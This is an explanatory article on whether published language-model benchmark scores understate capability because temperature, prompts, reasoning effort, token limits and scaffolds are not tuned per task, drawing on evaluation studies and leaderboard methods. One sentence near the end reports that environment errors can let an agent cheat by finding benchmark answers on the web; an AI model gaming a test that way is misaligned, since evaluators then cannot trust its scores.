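# Do published benchmark scores understate what language models can do because inference settings are not tuned for each task?

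## What a benchmark score is and which settings affect it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. For example, GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems with numeric answers, and a score of 90% means that nine in ten answers matched the answer key. Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, publish benchmark scores when they release a new model. Independent testers collect these scores on leaderboards, and buyers, researchers and governments use them as a rough measure of what a model can do.

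A benchmark score depends on both the model and how the test is run. Whoever runs the test chooses the wording of the question, the amount of randomness in the output, the maximum length of an answer, the amount of reasoning before the answer and the number of attempts. These choices are called inference settings, because "inference" means running a trained model. Evaluators choose different settings, and many keep the defaults of a provider, an evaluation library or a leaderboard. A model might therefore score higher with per-task tuning, which means choosing the settings separately for each benchmark without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. How much higher depends on how the settings work and what the score is meant to measure.

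### From token scores to text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a length limit.

The conversion uses a formula known as the softmax, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write with a temperature. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of drawing token i is

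P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between scores matter. Suppose there are just two tokens and their scores differ by 1. At T = 1 the likelier token has probability e / (e + 1), or 0.73. Lowering T to 0.5 doubles the effective difference, and the probability rises to 0.88; raising T to 2 halves the difference, and it falls to 0.62. As T approaches zero the top token takes all the probability. That limit is greedy decoding: always taking the most probable next token.

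High temperatures can seriously damage a model's answers. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model used in the paper gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3% at temperature 1 and 34.4% at temperature 3. The lost probability goes to other words, most of which would spoil the sentence. Even small risks add up over a long answer. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being ruinous, a 400-token answer would contain at least one ruinous token about a third of the time.

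For this reason most software can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. There are three common rules:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as "nucleus sampling", keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least p.
- Min-p, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed, keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's.

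Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, while top-p and min-p usually keep more when the probabilities are spread more evenly. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with probabilities 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Top-k with k = 2 keeps two tokens, while top-p with p = 0.85 and min-p with a fraction of 0.1 each keep one. If the probabilities are instead 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, top-k still keeps two, top-p keeps three and min-p keeps all four.

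The order in which software applies temperature and truncation also matters. Temperature divides all token scores by the same number, which doesn't change their ranking, so top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature. Top-p and min-p depend on the probabilities themselves, and La Rosa (2026) explains in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that they keep different tokens depending on whether the software applies the temperature before or after the cut. Two evaluators who both report "temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95" can therefore have run different procedures.

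### Prompts, limits, effort and scaffolds

The prompt is the text that the model receives. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) established the terms that evaluators still use for prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several (typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests of GPT-3). The examples are part of the prompt and do not change the model's weights.

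A chain-of-thought prompt asks for intermediate steps before the answer. For example, if a car park holds three cars and two more arrive, the model writes out the addition before answering that there are five. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, distinguish two ways to prompt for these steps: adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step", or including examples with their reasoning written out. Both make the answer longer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) lists as one advantage of the method that problems with more steps receive more computation. Changing a prompt's wording can therefore also change inference compute, the computation spent on producing answers, which evaluators measure in tokens, money or time.

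Token limits cap the length of the output. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, treats the cap as part of the measurement, since a response that hits it before stating a final answer earns no credit, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. A separate limit, the context window, restricts how much total text the model can take into account. For example, Anthropic lists a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.1.

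Many recent models generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and providers let users adjust how many through a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's levels run from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model supports all of them and the default differs between models. Anthropic has a similar effort parameter, which controls how many tokens Claude uses in a response. OpenAI counts reasoning tokens towards the output cap and warns that a response can reach the cap before any visible text appears, so it suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens to begin with. An evaluator who raises the effort without also raising the cap could therefore lower the score.

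For longer tasks, such as repairing a piece of software, the model runs as an agent inside a scaffold, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a fairly simple scaffold. On software tasks, it lets the model run shell commands and Python code. When the record of the work exceeds 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary that the model writes. It also allows repeated submissions, and the evaluator decides whether to tell the model that a submission was wrong. Each of these is a setting, and no list of settings can be complete because people can always write new scaffolds.

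### From text to a score

Marking a model's answers is hard because a question can usually be answered correctly in many different wordings. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" of the field, because the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Benchmark designers get around it by offering multiple-choice options, comparing the answer with a reference string, running the model's code against unit tests (small programs that check the code's behaviour), having a second model grade the answer, or paying people to grade it.

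When a model answers in free text, the marking software must first find the answer. La Rosa's software looks for the closing sentence that the prompt requested, such as "The final answer is 26". If that sentence is missing, it takes the last number in the text, and if there is no number, it marks the response wrong. Some multiple-choice tests skip generation and compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Sampling settings then don't affect the score, but the prompt still does.

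Evaluators who draw several answers per question must decide how to count them. Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt is correct, averaged over questions. Under greedy decoding, that probability should be 0 or 1 for each question, because the output is the same every time if other sources of randomness are removed (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026, *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*). At higher temperatures it lies between 0 and 1, and evaluators estimate it by averaging repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over questions.

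Majority voting means sampling several answers and submitting the most common one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for chain-of-thought prompts, on the theory that sound reasoning tends to agree on the result more often than faulty reasoning. Oracle selection means choosing the best attempt with knowledge of the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) notes that pass@k is equivalent to oracle selection, and that a programmer using autocomplete has no oracle and wants one good suggestion.

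Suppose a model answers a question five times, giving 12, 12, 15, 12 and 18, and the correct answer is 15. One attempt in five is correct. For the same model, a majority vote gives 12, which is wrong, while oracle selection gives 15, which is right.

### Writing the gap down

A score is thus a function of four things:

S(model, task, settings, compute)

The task includes the questions and the marking rule. Compute depends partly on the settings, since higher effort, longer prompts and more attempts all use more of it. It is still listed separately to distinguish two kinds of improvement. A tuning gain is a rise in score from better settings, such as a better prompt, at the same inference compute. A compute gain is a rise from using more inference compute, such as ten times as much, with the other settings unchanged. Verma advises reading an inference result as "a sentence, not a scalar",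 and that sentence would include roughly the four arguments of S.

The understatement can now have a definition. For a stated compute limit, it is

the highest S(model, task, settings, compute) reachable within the limit, minus S(model, task, default settings, default compute)

The first term has the same form as the problem in *Cost-Effective Hyperparameter Optimization for Large Language Model Generation Inference* (Wang, Liu and Awadallah, 2023), which is to find the configuration with the best average result among those whose average cost per question is within the budget. Their search can also change the model, which is fixed here.

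A claim that a benchmark understates a model's ability by some number of points is incomplete without a token limit. Suppose a model scores 60% under default settings, using 1,000 tokens per question. A better prompt and temperature raise the score to 63% with the same number of tokens. Higher reasoning effort alone raises it to 69% at 10,000 tokens, and the two changes together raise it to 71%. The understatement is then 3 points with a limit of 1,000 tokens and 11 points with a limit of 10,000. The separate gains of 3 points from tuning and 9 from compute do not add up to 11, and in general they need not.

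Under this definition, the understatement cannot be negative as long as the default run fits within the limit, because the default settings are among the candidates. The answer to whether published scores understate what models can do is therefore almost automatically yes, and only the size of the understatement is informative. The definition also concerns true average scores. An evaluator who tries fifty configurations on a small benchmark and reports the highest result will find a gap even where none exists, because some configuration will score above its true average by chance.

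### Three meanings of "capability"

Biderman and colleagues observe that people rarely care about a benchmark score itself and instead use it as a proxy for a broader ability that is hard to define. People who argue about whether scores understate what models can do often have different abilities in mind.

One is average performance under a common protocol, in which every model gets the same prompt, limits and number of attempts. In the notation, settings and compute are constants. A score obtained under that protocol measures this average directly, so it does not understate it, although a single run may land above or below the average by chance. If the protocol is a poor one, for example because its token limit cuts off most answers, the fix is to change it for every model, since tuning each model separately would abandon the common protocol. For the invented model, the capability is 60%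 and the understatement is zero.

That number is less useful to a company choosing a model for a particular job. The company will adjust the prompt and the effort anyway, and it wants the best performance within its budget. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) build a curve showing the best achievable performance at each level of cost. Their curve covers a whole pool of models and relies on oracle selection; in the version that picks among finished answers, they assume a judge that never errs and costs nothing. For one model and a user without an oracle, the equivalent is the highest S within the budget. Default scores understate it whenever other settings would score higher within the same budget. The invented model's capability in this sense is 63% at 1,000 tokens and 71% at 10,000.

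The remaining sense is the best performance a model can reach with no limit on spending. It matters most to people who assess dangerous abilities, because they worry about what a determined and well-funded group could get from a model. McFadyen and colleagues argue for testing at high compute for this reason, and add that results at low compute also matter because they bear on misuse by people with fewer resources. Any score from a finite budget is only a lower bound on this kind of capability. The invented model can reach at least 71%, and finding out how much higher it can go would require a longer run.

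"At any cost" also needs a rule for who picks the answer. When the temperature is above zero and sampling is not truncated, every token has some probability, so repeated sampling will eventually produce every answer that fits within the token limit. Even a very poor model's score would approach 100% on any benchmark with short answers if it had unlimited attempts and an oracle to pick out the correct answer. The third meaning is useful only if a real user could carry out the selection method, such as a majority vote or a set of unit tests that exists before the model starts work.

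## The settings behind published scores

The understatement defined above is measured from a score under default settings, but a model can have several sets of defaults. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of model developers, compared four public programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. All four use the same questions and answer options, but they differ in the instructions around the question, the system message (a standing instruction that comes before the user's text) and the default temperature.

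| Program | Instruction | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0.0 for models behind an API |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter in a fixed format | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the letter in a fixed format | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

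An evaluator who accepts the defaults gets greedy decoding from the first program and unmodified sampling from the third. OpenAI publishes two of the four programs, and even those two have different defaults. Two of the prompts also include an instruction to reason step by step, so the programs can differ in inference compute. Anyone who says a default score understates a model by two points therefore has to name the program and the token limit.

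On GPQA-Diamond, the choice of inference settings seems to matter little for recent models. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores match independent runs. It also tested several prompts and temperatures on one open model and found no statistically significant difference.

In 2023, scores on MMLU, a four-option test that covers 57 subjects, depended heavily on the program used to run it. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored far lower on Hugging Face's public leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs on the same models. The largest LLaMA model scored 63.6% with the code from the benchmark's creators, 63.7% with HELM, a suite from Stanford University, and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness.

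All three programs put five solved examples in the prompt, with slightly different wording, but they differed more in how they marked answers. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, HELM had the model write a letter, and the harness compared the probabilities of the complete answers. The harness lowered some scores but raised others. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, rose from 25.4% under the original code to 35.0% under the harness, and Falcon-40B overtook the largest LLaMA. EleutherAI's contributors later changed the harness to match the original code. In the notation above, the dispute was mainly about the task, which includes the marking rule, and only slightly about inference settings.

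### How evaluators choose their settings

Companies that run leaderboards have to settle these questions for hundreds of models at once. One of them, Artificial Analysis, combines nine benchmarks into a single index, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It runs the 40 questions of one science test five times each and 66 tasks in a computer terminal three times each, which gives about 200 answers per test. It runs the 3,000 questions of a knowledge test once. It scores the science and terminal tests by pass@1, so the repeats make the average more precise without giving the model extra chances.

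Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, in its November 2026 version, lists the settings for the company's speed tests. The temperature is 0 for models that answer directly and 0.6 for models that reason first, unless the model's creator specifies another value. The tests allow as many output tokens as the service does, up to 65,536, or up to 128,000 on services where models often reason for longer.

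Benchmark papers choose inference settings in several ways, the simplest of which is to use one value for every model. Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2026) did this in *FEM-Bench*, which asks models to write code for 33 problems in engineering simulation. They used a default temperature of 0.1 and set reasoning to "high" wherever a model supported it. They justified the low temperature by common practice in code-generation research and by providers' advice for analytical tasks. They put more work into the prompt, refining the templates repeatedly and then running an automatic prompt optimiser, which found no general improvement.

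A second policy is to use the settings each provider recommends. In *AIDABench*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 603 office tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets and drawing charts. They explicitly ruled out tuning for the task to keep the comparison fair and reproducible. Instead, they used each provider's recommended temperature, as well as its top-p and top-k where specified. The temperature was therefore 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.6 or 0.7 for the Qwen models and 1.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. All models got the same prompt and tool.

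Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used the default inference settings in *L2-Bench*. They wanted to measure what an ordinary business customer would encounter, so they ran nine models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon on 1,000 tasks in planning and teaching language lessons. The defaults they could document include a temperature of 1.0 for the Gemini, OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Providers do not document every default, so an evaluator who uses them may not know all the settings.

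Edgell and colleagues did tune how the test is graded. A second model grades the answers, and they tried nine combinations of grading model and prompt. Agreement with human raters ranged from 82.8% to 91.1%. They chose the final combination for its stability and cost as well as its accuracy.

These policies lead to quite different settings for similar models. Yang and colleagues list Google's suggested temperature for Gemini 3 Pro, which is ten times the default in the engineering benchmark. None of the policies involves comparing temperatures on the benchmark itself, so the resulting scores don't show how much a better temperature would add. A provider's recommendation probably captures part of any gain common to many tasks, but the provider didn't choose it for that particular benchmark.

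A single table can also mix policies for choosing settings. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal assistants improve when they can reuse what they saved in earlier sessions. Six of the seven models ran at temperature 0, while GPT-5.4 ran at its default of 1.0. Reasoning was off for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at medium effort for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and at high effort for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Five models had an output limit of 16,384 tokens, and the requests to the other two set no limit.

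The paper's main result compares each model with and without access to saved experience, keeping every other setting the same, so the mixture does not undermine it. The mixture does affect comparisons between models, because if Opus scores higher than Sonnet in that table, part of the difference may come from the reasoning that only Opus did.

The number of attempts can also change a ranking. Yang and colleagues order their main table by the best of three runs, which gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 70.8, compared with 59.4 for a single run. Kimi K2 Thinking ranks seventh in that table but would rank fourth by single runs. In the engineering benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of the 33 tasks at least once in five attempts and 26 in all five, so its score is 91% or 79% depending on which count is used.

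### Settings that evaluators cannot change

Some services limit the user's control over sampling. Yang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 ignores sampling parameters in thinking mode, so they left those parameters unset. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they advise setting either the temperature or top-p, but not both. According to Epoch AI, when several companies host the same open model, the available sampling parameters depend on the host.

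If a service rejects a parameter with an error, the evaluator learns of the problem at once, but a service that silently ignores the parameter can mislead the evaluator. Xue and colleagues' table lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning switched on and a temperature of 0. If its thinking mode ignores temperature, as V3.2's does, the zero had no effect. Someone who tried ten temperatures on a service that ignores temperature would get ten noisy measurements of the same configuration, and the highest score would look like a gain from tuning.

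When a service fixes the temperature, users can still vary the prompt, the reasoning effort, the token limit, the number of attempts and, for agents, the scaffold. Gains from raising the effort, token limit or number of attempts come mostly from using more compute. At a fixed compute budget, any gain from tuning would come largely from the prompt and the scaffold. Epoch AI reports that scaffolds have large effects on software tasks.

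The hosting service imposes this restriction. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines controls the sampling software and can set any temperature. A published score can therefore understate what the same weights can do by more for a group with its own hardware than for a customer of the hosted version, because the group has more settings to choose from.

### Answers lost to faults

Some scores are low because of errors during the run. Epoch AI tested several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's score depended on the host.

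There were several causes. Some hosts rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, and the software marked the answer wrong after three retries. Others returned empty or truncated responses before the model had reached its token limit, or enforced a lower limit than they advertised. A few responses ran past a ten-minute timeout. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, also did not send the correct reasoning effort to Amazon Bedrock, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. An evaluator who saw only those results might have concluded that extra reasoning does not help on this test.

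Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers here to expose the differences between hosts. For scores on its own benchmarking site, it makes sure no errors remain, except in what it calls pathological cases. Hosts also did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the established Qwen3. Early scores of open models are therefore especially at risk from hosting problems, and they often attract the most attention.

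Xue and colleagues score any episode that crashes or exceeds its time limit as zero and do not rerun it. The limit is 300 seconds with their main scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 took 258 seconds on average. They attribute this to slow responses from the service. An average so close to the limit suggests that some episodes failed for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. They raised the limit to 1,200 seconds for Agent-Zero, a scaffold that splits work among several agents, after many runs timed out at 300.

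The interface between the evaluator's software and the model can lower scores even more. Most providers accept requests in OpenAI's Chat Completions format, which lets an evaluator test many models with the same code, but some features work only through a provider's own interface. Two companies have reported the effect for interfaces they built. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated user. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% from its newer Responses interface on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks.

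These losses can make a published score understate what a model can do, but they are not evidence of missing tuning. When a host cuts off an answer early or drops the effort setting, the evaluator has already chosen the settings and the run has failed to apply them. An answer lost to a rate limit scores zero at every temperature, and repeating the request recovers it. Fixing these failures doesn't require a search over settings, so there is no risk of picking a lucky result, and the fix helps on every benchmark that uses the same service.

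The MiniMax case is less clear because the evaluator does choose the interface. But the better interface probably depends much more on the model than on the task, so an evaluator can switch once and keep the new interface for later tests.

Limits that the evaluator sets on purpose are a separate case. Yang and colleagues allow each model 20 rounds of running code and state this limit in the prompt. Running out of rounds caused 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failures on question answering, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed mostly because of calculation errors. A higher limit would probably raise DeepSeek's score, but the gain would come from using more compute. The same distinction applies to token limits. Epoch AI found that the larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper test on GPQA-Diamond. If an evaluator requests 64,000 tokens and the host stops the model at 16,000, the lower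 score is the result of a fault, but if the evaluator requests 16,000, the score is a valid measurement at a small budget.

Evaluators also have to decide how to score tasks they could not run, and this choice can change the result. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, it could run only 477 of the 500 tasks because of problems with the test environment. If a model solved 334 of those 477, its score would be 70.0% if the evaluator left out the missing tasks and 66.8% if the evaluator counted them as failures.

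Faults can also raise scores. Epoch AI warns that an error in the test environment sometimes lets an agent cheat, for example by finding the benchmark's answers on the web. But in most of the cases above, the fault lowered the score by removing correct answers.

### What evaluators leave unrecorded

For most published scores, an outsider cannot find out which policy the evaluator followed. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether the records contained the fields needed to repeat the run, mainly temperature, top-p, maximum tokens, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. At least one required field was missing in 96.5% of cases.

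Each case in that figure is a combination of a model, a benchmark and a specific metric, so the percentage does not apply directly to the roughly 102,000 individual results in the collection (the paper gives 101,955 in its introduction and 101,843 in its abstract). The measure is also strict, since a record that lacks one required field counts the same as a record that lacks them all. The shared database collects results through automatic converters and voluntary contributions, so it may lack settings that an evaluator published in an appendix. The share of scores whose settings nobody published anywhere is therefore probably lower than 96.5%.

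Developers' own reports are the least complete. Where a developer and an outside group had both reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside groups' records contained 16.6% of the fields and the developers' records contained none. The missing records weaken the assumption that published scores come from untuned settings, because a developer who tried twenty prompts and reported the best would leave the same blank record as one who ran a library's defaults. In the first case, further tuning might add very little, and the published score might even be too high.

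Published scores can rarely be checked against another party's measurements, because 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in the collection have scores from only one party. In 51.9% of the groups where several organisations have reported the same metric, their scores differ by more than the paper's 5% threshold. There are few such groups, and they may not be typical. The disagreement could come from settings, marking rules, faults or chance.

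The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the audit, asks evaluators who contribute results to disclose their decoding settings, reasoning budget, output length, testing software and version, context handling, test set and number of attempts.

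## How much temperature and other sampling settings change scores

Most published records leave out the settings, so evidence about temperature has to come from experiments that vary it while keeping the model, questions and prompt the same. In the experiments below, the best temperature usually beats an ordinary one by a point or two on a single attempt. The large exceptions are mostly older open models on code and maths, whose scores can differ by more than 20 points between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1.0.

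Orly and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used four open models: OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, Mistral 7B Instruct, and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B ("B" stands for billion parameters). The benchmarks were LiveCodeBench (programming problems), MATH-500 (500 maths problems) and Hi-ToM (multiple-choice questions about what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs). For each question they typically drew 1,500 answers at each of 16 to 38 temperatures between 0.075 and 4.2, which took about 14,000 hours of processor time. With 1,500 answers, a question's success rate at one temperature has a standard error of at most 1.3 percentage points, so they could follow questions individually.

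### How one question responds to temperature

Orly and colleagues use "temperature profile" to mean the curve showing how a model's probability of answering a question correctly changes with temperature. The curve starts at 0 or 1 under greedy decoding and falls to nearly 0 at very high temperatures. In between, a little randomness can move the model off a wrong path, but more introduces new mistakes. This trade-off produced a single peak in nearly every profile.

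A profile with one peak and those two ends can take only two shapes. If the greedy answer is right, the curve starts at 1 and falls, so the best temperature is zero. If the greedy answer is wrong, the curve starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls, so the best temperature is above zero. Many curves with the second shape peak only just above zero. They come from easy questions on which the greedy answer happens to be wrong and a small increase in temperature is enough to correct it.

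The paper's fitting method allows only one peak, so its smooth curves make the single peak look more certain than it is. The measured profiles are better evidence for a single peak, since very few departed from this pattern and most of those departures were hard to tell from noise.

Harder questions share fewer good temperatures. The paper measures a question's hardness by the number of attempts, at its best temperature, that give a 63% chance of at least one success (exactly 1 − 1/e, which simplifies the algebra). A question the model solves 1% of the time at that temperature has a hardness of about 100. A temperature counts as efficient for a question if it gives at least half the question's peak success rate.

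The range of efficient temperatures narrows slowly as questions get harder. On MATH-500, each tenfold increase in hardness narrows it by about 0.39 for Qwen3-8B and 0.05 for Mistral. One temperature is efficient for all the easiest MATH-500 questions. Near the hard end, the best shared temperature is efficient for a third to two thirds of the questions, depending on the model. On Hi-ToM, the best shared temperature is efficient for at least 83% of questions at every level of hardness.

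The best temperature also tends to be higher for harder questions. Excluding questions whose best temperature is near zero, the average best temperature for GPT OSS on Hi-ToM rises from 0.93 to 1.50 as questions get harder. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, however, the average falls from 1.14 to 0.99.

### One temperature for a whole benchmark

An evaluator normally sets one temperature for all the questions, which forces a compromise. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and greedy decoding solves A but not B:

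| Temperature | Question A | Question B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 65% | 40% | 52.5% |

The best single temperature is 0.4, although it isn't the best for either question. Setting a separate temperature for each question would give 70%, but the evaluator would have to know in advance which questions greedy decoding gets wrong. In this example, per-task tuning gains 5 points over greedy decoding and 2.5 points over a temperature of 0.8. On a real benchmark, hundreds of such gains and losses partly cancel, so the average can change little over a wide range of temperatures.

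The LiveCodeBench results of Orly and colleagues show how flat. These are pass@1 scores:

| Model | Best temperature | Score at best | At 0.1 | At 0.7 | At 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 20B | 0.9 | 40.8% | 34.4% | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.3 | 18.6% | 17.8% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 58.5% | 58.5% | 57.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.7 | 5.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

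These scores exclude every question whose success rate stays below 0.1% at all temperatures, which makes both the scores and the differences larger than they would be on the full benchmark. Mistral's row covers only 359 of 975 questions. Averaged over all the questions each model was given, moving from a temperature of 1.0 to the best temperature adds about 0.5 points for GPT OSS, 0.8 for Qwen3-8B, 1.2 for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.6 for Mistral. Starting from 0.7, no model gains more than about 0.6 points.

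The gains are different when the starting temperature is 0.1. GPT OSS gains about 5 points on the full set and Qwen3-0.6B about 3, while Qwen3-8B gains nothing. The engineering benchmark described earlier used 0.1 for every model. On LiveCodeBench, that setting would suit Qwen3-8B but noticeably lower GPT OSS's score.

The best temperature for one model also changes from benchmark to benchmark, which is the main argument for tuning it per task. For single attempts, Qwen3-8B does best at 0.1 on LiveCodeBench, 0.9 on MATH-500 and 2.5 on Hi-ToM. The Hi-ToM value partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, since they kept only those with a success rate below 30% at every temperature in a first round of sampling. Both Qwen3 models ran with their thinking mode off on MATH-500 and Hi-ToM, and GPT OSS went straight to its final answer. The best temperatures could be quite different for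 models that reason at length before answering.

Tuning temperature separately for each part of a benchmark adds little over tuning it once for the whole benchmark. Orly and colleagues split each benchmark by labels such as subject and difficulty, and compared the temperature chosen on the whole benchmark with the best one for each part. In 2,688 comparisons across models, parts and numbers of attempts, the shared temperature lowered the part's score by at least 10% only 15 times. With a single attempt, it lowered the score by at least 1% in about a quarter of cases. These are relative losses, so losing 1% of a score of 60% means losing 0.6 points.

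### Temperature when a model gets several attempts

Mixing temperatures doesn't help with one attempt per question, because the average score across several temperatures cannot exceed the score at the best one. With more attempts, an evaluator scoring pass@k could sample some answers at a low temperature and others at a high one. Orly and colleagues worked out the best mix for each k up to 1,024 and found that it beats every fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of k.

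That figure is relative. For example, Mistral at a fixed temperature of 0.7 scores 17.1% on LiveCodeBench with one attempt, against 18.6% for the best allocation, a relative difference of 9%, or 1.5 percentage points.

Most of the advantage disappears if the evaluator can choose a different single temperature for each number of attempts. Mistral does best at 0.3 with one attempt and at 1.0 with 512. With 512 attempts, it solves 66.0% of the questions at 0.3 and 89.1% at 1.0. When the single temperature is tuned this way, the best mix leads by at most half a percentage point in the paper's LiveCodeBench tables (64.8% against 64.3%, for Qwen3-8B with two attempts).

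The two-question benchmark behaves the same way. Allowing a second attempt raises the best single temperature from 0.4 to 0.8. With both attempts at 0.4, the model solves A 99% of the time and B 36% of the time, an average of 67.5%. With both at 0.8, the average is 75.9%, because B benefits from the higher temperature and the second attempt makes up for most of the harm to A. No mix of the three temperatures reaches 75.9%, and one attempt at 0 and one at 0.8 gives only 70%.

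Mixing temperatures helps so little partly because it divides the attempts. Suppose a model solves one hard question 2% of the time at a low temperature and never at a high one, and the reverse is true for a second question. With 100 attempts per question, split evenly between the two temperatures, it has a 64% chance of solving each. Making all 100 attempts at a temperature in between raises that chance to 78% if the model solves each question 1.5% of the time there, but lowers it to 39% if the rate is only 0.5%. The two approaches break even when the rate is close to 1%, half the peak rate, which is why the paper uses half the peak to define an efficient temperature.

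The other reason is that most questions hardly respond to the choice. With 100 attempts, a model will almost certainly solve a question that it gets right 20% of the time, and will almost certainly fail one that it gets right once in a million tries. A modest change in temperature matters only for questions in the middle. If a question has hardness H, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − exp(−k/H). The effect of a small percentage change in the number of attempts is proportional to

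(k/H) × exp(−k/H)

which is largest when H equals k. A small percentage change in H has the same effect with the opposite sign, so the expression also measures sensitivity to temperature. It stays above about a third of its maximum over a roughly twentyfold range of hardness. For a single attempt, that range covers questions that the model solves between about 15% and 96% of the time. Questions of similar hardness mostly share good temperatures, so one temperature chosen for the right k serves nearly all the questions that matter.

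For pass@1, the shortfall in ordinary scores is therefore the difference between the score at the evaluator's temperature and the score at the best single temperature. On LiveCodeBench, that difference was 0.5 to 1.6 points for an evaluator who started at 1.0. The 10% figure does not estimate how far ordinary scores fall short.

### Greedy decoding and sampling in older models

Sampling at temperature 1.0 could lower earlier models' scores far more. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 runs sampled at temperature 1.0 without truncation. The table gives the greedy score followed by the sampled average for four of the paper's seven main models. HumanEval tests short Python functions, and MMLU-Redux is a corrected subset of MMLU.

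| Model | HumanEval | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.6 / 84.1 | 84.5 / 83.8 | 82.6 / 82.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 64.6 / 49.3 | 85.4 / 81.7 | 83.2 / 82.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.7 / 48.2 | 83.5 / 72.0 | 64.4 / 61.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5 / 31.8 | 67.6 / 64.4 | 47.8 / 50.7 |

Greedy decoding scored higher than sampling on code and maths for all seven models. One wrong token can make a program or a calculation fail. The two methods differed by less than 3 points on the multiple-choice knowledge test. Sampling scored slightly higher for six of the seven models on AlpacaEval, in which another model judges responses to fairly simple open-ended requests.

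Choosing between greedy decoding and sampling can also reverse a ranking. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult technical requests, Qwen2-7B beats Llama-3-8B 23.7 to 23.5 with greedy decoding but loses 16.1 to 18.4 with sampling.

Song and colleagues also ran Llama-3-8B at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. The multiple-choice score barely changed between 0 and 1.0, but at 1.5 the model struggled to solve maths and coding problems.

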